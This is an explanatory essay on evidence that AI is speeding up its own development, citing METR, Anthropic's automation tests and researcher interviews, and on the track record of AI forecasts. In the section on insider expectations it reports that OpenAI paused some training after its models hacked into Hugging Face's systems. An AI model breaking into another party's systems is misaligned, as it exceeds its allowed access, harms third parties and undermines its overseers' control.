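Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, overall, METR estimated that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was very unsure of that number. If the number is right, AI alone raised the pace to roughly 1.7 or 1.8 times the earlier pace. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant, so AI can speed up research considerably before it does any research on its own.

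Employees could be 12 times as productive while their company progresses only twice as fast. If labour has a weight of one-third in research, making it 12 times as productive raises total research effort only about 2.3 times. The gap between the two figures therefore does not prove that the staff were exaggerating, but a company cannot use its employees' estimates of their own productivity to measure how fast it is progressing.

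The pace of progress can also double for reasons other than AI doing research. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers started training models to reason step by step. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the latest acceleration. Its case for crediting AI is harder to check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

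Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Its researchers disagreed about some of the evidence. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they also had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations shaped their conclusion.

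Outsiders also can't tell how much of the recent progress comes from better algorithms, because estimates of the computing power used to train models since 2024 are uncertain, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Researchers usually attribute to algorithms any progress that computing power doesn't explain, so overestimating computing power leads them to underestimate algorithmic progress. Even if better algorithms account for much of the progress, people rather than AI may have found most of them.

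OpenAI gives AI less of the credit for AI progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure of how badly the company's models predict text held back from training. The error fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. Progress on this measure sped up steeply in 2026, but OpenAI attributes that mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The difference between the two companies may be real, but they also use different measures, and AI may help more with the later stages of training, which affect benchmark scores but not this measure.

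Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress, because they consist of tasks that are easy to check. METR gives this as one reason its estimate could be too high, and adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reports that the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, according to *Our latest work*.

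These findings make it doubtful that AI could soon replace researchers altogether. They are weaker evidence against METR's estimate, because an assistant can speed up research without being good enough to hire. Public models also lag behind the companies' internal models. Adding results from unreleased models raised the estimate for Anthropic from 1.7, the company's own earlier figure, to 1.9.

### Doing experiments and choosing them

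Claude is already better than people at some research tasks with a fixed goal. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make a small AI training program run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These multiples depend on how inefficient the original program is, so they don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

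In a more open-ended test, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents a research problem about whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's when trained on correct answers. For example, if the weak model scored 60% and the strong model trained on correct answers scored 80%, reaching 70% would close half of the gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

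Choosing what to investigate is harder to test. Anthropic searched records of its researchers working with Claude and picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to each of those moments and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's step as better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

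The selection favours the models because the researcher is known to have chosen badly in every case. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 cases in which the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time against bad choices and 20% against strong ones, it would beat researchers more than half the time only if over two-thirds of their choices were bad. Nobody has published the real proportion, but it is unlikely to be that high among researchers Anthropic chose to hire. The second test also suggests that the judge does not automatically prefer Claude's suggestions.

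So Claude could already help researchers by catching some of their mistakes, but the test is no reason to let it choose the direction of research alone. Anthropic argues that this matters less than it seems, because most AI progress comes from trying many small improvements and only rarely from a great idea. That is probably true of the past few years. But if Claude takes over the small improvements, progress will depend more on the decisions still left to people, as in the weak-links argument about the economy.

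### What insiders and forecasters expect

AI researchers broadly agree that AI will do more and more of their work, but they disagree about what happens after that. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

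The academics interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies. Company researchers see unreleased models and internal results, which gives them better information about the next year or two. But their careers, and often the value of their shares, depend on rapid progress, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join such companies. The interviews can't show which of these explains the difference. The sample was also far from random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations.

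Numerical forecasts are rarer. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a METR pilot study in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective computing power (the amount of computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would grow three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, gave it 8%. If effective computing power normally grew tenfold a year, a threefold acceleration would mean three years of growth in one, or a thousandfold increase. METR later found that benchmark scores at Anthropic were improving twice as fast as before. That makes a threefold acceleration seem closer, but the finding covers only one company and does not show that effective computing power is growing twice as fast.

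In May 2026 Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model would be able to train its successor on its own by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Clark's forecast does not directly contradict the superforecasters' 8%, because full automation need not bring lasting acceleration, and progress could become three times as fast while people still ran the research. But anyone who accepted both forecasts would have to think that automation will probably come without much acceleration by 2029.

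In autumn 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI now says it is making strong progress towards the second goal. It is unclear whether it met the first. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI published an update on automating research in early September 2026. In the update, OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused some training after its models hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

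Whether the best models will qualify as interns by September depends on what an intern has to do. By then they could probably complete most of a well-described task under supervision, but Epoch AI's results from November suggest that they could not meet a normal employer's standard across everyday work. The 2028 target will be just as hard to judge unless OpenAI says in advance what would count as success.

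### What would show the loop closing

The most useful measurement would be how much more research a company gets done each time its models improve, with staff and chips held constant. A company could measure this by randomly assigning its research teams either the new model or the old one and giving each team the same computing power. Suppose the new model scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If teams with the old model make training 10% more efficient in a month and teams with the new model make it 11.5% more efficient, that one point has raised research output by 15%, about the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. No company has published such a comparison.

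Three ordinary figures, published together every few months, would be the next best evidence. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research spending is split between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Staff numbers at the leading companies have been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips more than threefold. That growth could itself produce rapid progress, so rapid progress doesn't show that AI is causing it. If efficiency gains kept accelerating after staff and chip numbers stopped growing, AI would be almost the only possible explanation.

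Anthropic plans to publish its automation index regularly, according to Mint. A large share of work at AL5 would show that AI was doing research without people, but would not by itself show that progress was accelerating. Among the measurements published so far, METR's comes closest to detecting whether AI is speeding up its own development, because it tracks the pace of progress and tries to separate AI's contribution from that of computing power. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. If a repeat of the study in late 2027 found models improving four times as fast as before October 2025, with staff and chips growing no faster than they do now, that would be strong evidence that AI was accelerating its own progress.

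## How accurate such forecasts have been

People who made checkable forecasts about AI in recent years mostly underestimated how fast models would improve and how much revenue they would bring in. Most correctly expected little change in GDP or employment by now. But these forecasts covered only one to five years and mostly concerned test scores, so their accuracy is a poor guide to how well anyone can predict world GDP in 2030 or an intelligence explosion.

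### What makes a forecast worth trusting

A forecast can be checked only if it predicts something specific, such as a company reaching a given revenue by a given December, which its accounts can confirm. "AI will transform the economy" is too vague to be proved wrong. The definition also has to stay fixed until the forecast is checked. In one survey for 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion, but OpenAI stopped rating that risk in April, so the question was never resolved.

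The forecaster should also state odds, because almost nothing can refute a claim that AI "could" do something. The forecaster's record on similar questions shows how far to trust those odds, and a forecaster who gains nothing from a particular answer has less reason to distort them. PwC's $15.7 trillion forecast has a date and a definition. But PwC sells advice on AI, gave no odds, and measured the gain against an economy without AI, which nobody will observe.

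Even careful organisers can misreport what forecasters predicted. LEAP is a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. For one question, the organisers asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge AI's progress, but reported the answers as the probability of that progress. They corrected the error after readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed it out.

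Forecasters can be accurate, calibrated, both or neither. They are accurate if the probabilities they give are close to what happened, and calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. One forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Another gives 90% on the days it rains and 10% on the days it doesn't. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because it rained on all of the 90% days instead of about 90% of them, but far more accurate. A common measure of error is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. It is 0.21 for the first forecaster and 0.01 for the second.

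### One year ahead

The website AI Digest ran a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what actually happened.

| Question | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
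| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts were close on most benchmarks but far too low on Cybench. The FrontierMath median of 40% was almost exactly right, partly because errors cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement guessed too low, and people who answered afterwards guessed slightly too high.

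Revenue was the biggest miss, and the organisers caused part of it. They gave forecasters a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic were already at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline. If forecasters had applied the same multiple to $6.4 billion, they would have predicted about $21.8 billion, so the outdated baseline would account for about 40% of the $14.4 billion shortfall. Epoch AI instead assumed that forecasters would have tripled the correct baseline to $19.2 billion, which reduces that share to a little over a fifth. Either way, most of the miss came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose about 4.8-fold in a year.

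Confusion over definitions could also have contributed. OpenAI and Anthropic took in about $18 billion during 2025, so $16 billion would have been a good forecast of the year's sales. But of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant revenue for the full year.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting who came third in the survey, made the same mistake to a greater degree. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports having overestimated almost every benchmark while expecting only about $17 billion of revenue. Critics usually accuse people who expect fast AI progress of the opposite mistake, trusting test scores too much and overestimating how useful the models are. For December 2026, Cotra forecast $110 billion of revenue, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI and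 Anthropic had passed $110 billion by the end of September.

Some respondents to the survey also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it. The average across all seven questions in the table was 77%, which suggests that the group was fairly well calibrated overall but overconfident about revenue. Seven questions are a small test, however many people answer them, because everyone who relied on the same outdated baseline would make similar errors.

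The organisers recruited mainly through social media and their own newsletter. Half the respondents expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and they scored about as well as those who expected it later. A year of results therefore gave no indication of which group was right about the longer run.

### Eighteen months, and who chose the questions

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from 2025 with results up to October 2026. He used questions from LEAP, in which he had taken part, along with less formal numbers from an article of his own and company leaders' public statements. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally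 took six to 18 months.

Todd's forecasts were bolder than most, but still too low on several questions. In August 2025 he expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. He expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the same date, but models scored 53% a year early. Most forecasters expected models to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and models did so in April. Superforecasters expected the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high.

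The largest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a $1 million award. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents solved one of the prize problems with a computer-checked proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Cotra had thought AI was unlikely to be able to write a paper fit for a top mathematics journal from scratch by the end of 2026.

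Todd's individual comparisons are stronger evidence than his ranking of the groups. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote the LEAP questions, but Todd chose which ones to discuss, graded his own article, and judged company leaders by their public remarks rather than by answers to the same questions. He has also argued since March 2025 that AI might match people at most work by 2030, and the results he reports support that view. Many of the questions overlap, so when models improved faster than expected, forecasters were wrong about mathematics, programming and task length all at once, which is closer to one large error than to several.

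A different choice of questions gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the "loudest public predictions". Only one of the five settled so far came true, the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code. Five hand-picked forecasts are far too few to measure anyone's reliability, but they show that someone could fairly cite the past two years as evidence of either hype or excessive caution.

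### Longer records

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate, weapons and disease. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had known outcomes, including these four about AI.

| What AI achieved | Odds given by superforecasters | Odds given by experts |
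|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' odds would have implied a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' odds about 1 in 500. The outcomes were not independent, because the same general advance in language models drove all four, but both groups still clearly underestimated progress.

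Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in either group did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

Forecasters had made the same mistake about AI a year earlier. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters greatly underestimated how well the best model would score on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. They expected 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely.

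The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months. The report has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. With partial hits counted as half, the predictions scored 75% on what companies would build and adopt, but only 38% on investment and on geopolitics. Many of the misses came true later. The 2023 report, for example, predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but it took longer than that.

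The authors grade their own forecasts, though they publish their reasons. They choose events that would be surprising, so a score of 33 out of 69 is better than it sounds. Because they give no odds, nobody can test their calibration.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, made a longer and riskier forecast in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. His essay *What 2026 Looks Like* predicted AI's development year by year. Collier (2026) reviewed the forecast with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, groups of AI agents checking one another's work, and AI assistants maturing in 2026. He also foresaw American restrictions on chip exports to China, but expected them in 2024, and they came in 2022. He was wrong that developers would train agents largely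 on games, that the chip shortage would ease in 2024, and that AI propaganda would split the internet into separate political worlds.

The essay is impressive, but Kokotajlo says he was partly lucky with the exact years. It gave no odds for its separate claims, and people still discuss it because so much of it came true. The AI Digest survey is a fairer test because everyone answered before the results were known. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413, and two colleagues came 10th and 16th. He and one of those colleagues had their worst results on RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress than occurred. RE-Bench is the benchmark closest to AI research, and the automation of that research drives the plot of *AI 2027*.

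### Capability, sales and the wider economy

The errors run in both directions. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of technical progress but underestimated sales. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would have $38 billion of annualised revenue in September 2026, but Anthropic had well over $60 billion that month.

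Forecasters have often been too optimistic about things that people have to build. Kokotajlo thinks he overestimated how quickly companies would open new chip factories, though he denies making this mistake about the physical world in general and points out that he predicted no self-driving cars. In the 2022 tournament, the same people who underestimated AI overestimated green technology. Superforecasters expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. A 2023 Open Philanthropy analysis of an earlier AI forecasting tournament found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

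A forecast can also be right about the technology and wrong about its effect on jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. In an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton says regulators have since approved about a hundred AI systems for reading scans. But cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans. Hinton had also based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to patients. Anyone converting the share of tasks AI can do into jobs or GDP could likewise overlook growth in demand or define a job too narrowly.

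On GDP, the forecasters who expected AI to have little effect have been the most accurate so far. Most LEAP forecasters, Todd and Kokotajlo all expected no large effect by 2026, while McKinsey's 2013 range for automating knowledge work in 2025 was probably several times too high. But predicting that GDP would stay near its trend for a year or two takes little skill, because it nearly always does. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that AI has improved as fast as its enthusiasts predicted, but asks where the growth and the job losses are.

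### Dates for superintelligence

People have been putting dates on machines that outthink everyone for more than 60 years.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, before 2001 | Wrong |
| Vernor Vinge, mathematician and novelist | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
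| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 and a "singularity" in 2045 | Open |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Superhuman AI by the end of 2027 | Open |

By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his own date from about 2027 to about 2030, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). *AI 2027* described the course of events its authors thought most likely, and a forecaster's most likely year can be earlier than the year by which the odds reach 50%. If events continued at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, they would reach its end-of-2027 stage between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

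Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 dated predictions of AI and found that the most common were 15 to 25 years ahead. Such a date is close enough to attract interest, but the forecaster won't have to explain a miss for a long time. A related paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five predictions, including those of the 1956 Dartmouth conference and Kurzweil's from the 1990s. According to Armstrong's summary, experts were generally overconfident, and explicit models did better than their judgement.

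The best-known finding from the 95 predictions, that experts did no better than amateurs, rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced the mistake to a spreadsheet column that Armstrong and Sotala had misread. The column recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts, and several people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge the error. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models do most of the drafting, repeated the finding in 2026 without the correction. The data still show that AI researchers and futurists favored dates 10 to 25 years ahead. The predictions also differ by about a century, as AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes, so most of them must be wrong.

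Forecast dates have recently moved much closer. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median year for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. But the researchers put the full automation of labour in 2116. A machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to the wording.

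Researchers have also estimated the odds of an intelligence explosion, but nobody can check those estimates until human-level AI arrives. An older survey, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), asked how soon after reaching human level machines would greatly surpass people in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of this within two years and 75% within 30.

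### Why a good year says little about 2030

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months. A 2015 study, described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This gives little indication of how accurate they would be four years ahead, let alone 20. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-run risks.

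Practice on ordinary questions may also fail to prepare anyone to estimate what GDP would have been without AI. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on standard questions, but they did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

Such conditional forecasts may never be tested. The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected growth of about 3.5% a year in the rapid-progress scenario, to which they gave a 14% chance. If that 14% is right, there is an 86% chance that the scenario won't occur and their growth forecast can't be checked.

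Long-run growth is very uncertain even without AI. In *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (2018), Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus combined a survey of experts with a statistical analysis of past growth. Their median forecast was that world GDP per person would grow 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. At 2.1%, it would be 6.5 times as high in 2100 as in 2010. It would be about 2.4 times as high if growth were one standard deviation lower, at 1.0%, and 17 times as high if growth were one standard deviation higher, at 3.2%.

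Smaller errors of this kind could hide AI's effect. PwC assumed that without new AI the world economy would grow by about 3% a year from 2016. If the true rate were half a percentage point lower, the economy in 2030 would be nearly 7% smaller than PwC's baseline, enough to hide about half of a 14% gain from AI. An equal error in the other direction would make AI look responsible for growth that would have happened anyway.

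Past growth is even less useful for predicting an explosion. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares published scenarios that run from 2.19% annual growth, based on Acemoglu's estimate, to 30% or more. After ten years, the economy would be 1.24 times its present size at 2.19% and nearly 14 times at 30%. The world economy has never grown at 30% a year, so no forecaster has a record of predicting such growth, and estimates of whether AI research would speed up or slow down are too wide to make up for that. The lack of a precedent is a reason to give an explosion low odds, but not zero. Kokotajlo points out that the same reasoning would have ruled out the Industrial Revolution, and Collier replies that betting against one would have been correct in almost any earlier year.

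### What forecasters stand to gain

Like market researchers, AI companies have a reason to prefer high figures. They need investors to pay for data centres years before the revenue arrives, and forecasts of enormous sales help them raise the money. Forecasts of imminent superintelligence also help them recruit. Campaigners for stricter regulation get more attention if the danger seems close. Their opponents benefit from failed predictions. Townhall, for example, uses Hinton's mistake about radiologists to argue against regulating AI.

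Companies can also influence the tests that settle a forecast. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when OpenAI announced o3's score. OpenAI reported a score of about 25%, while Epoch AI's test gave about 19%. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey started from OpenAI's figure, but the survey used Epoch AI's tests to judge their forecasts.

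Forecasts can help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling. Chip makers then planned around it because they expected to lose customers if they fell behind. A forecast of huge AI revenue could likewise attract the investment that makes better models possible. A GDP forecast is less likely to have this effect, because GDP depends on millions of firms that have no reason to meet a consultancy's target.

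Forecasters with a stake in the answer can still be right. By Todd's account, company leaders' forecasts were closer than superforecasters', perhaps because the leaders had seen unreleased models. Prizes and betting markets reward people for being accurate rather than persuasive, but they work best on questions that are settled soon, and a bet on GDP in 2030 won't pay out for more than three years.
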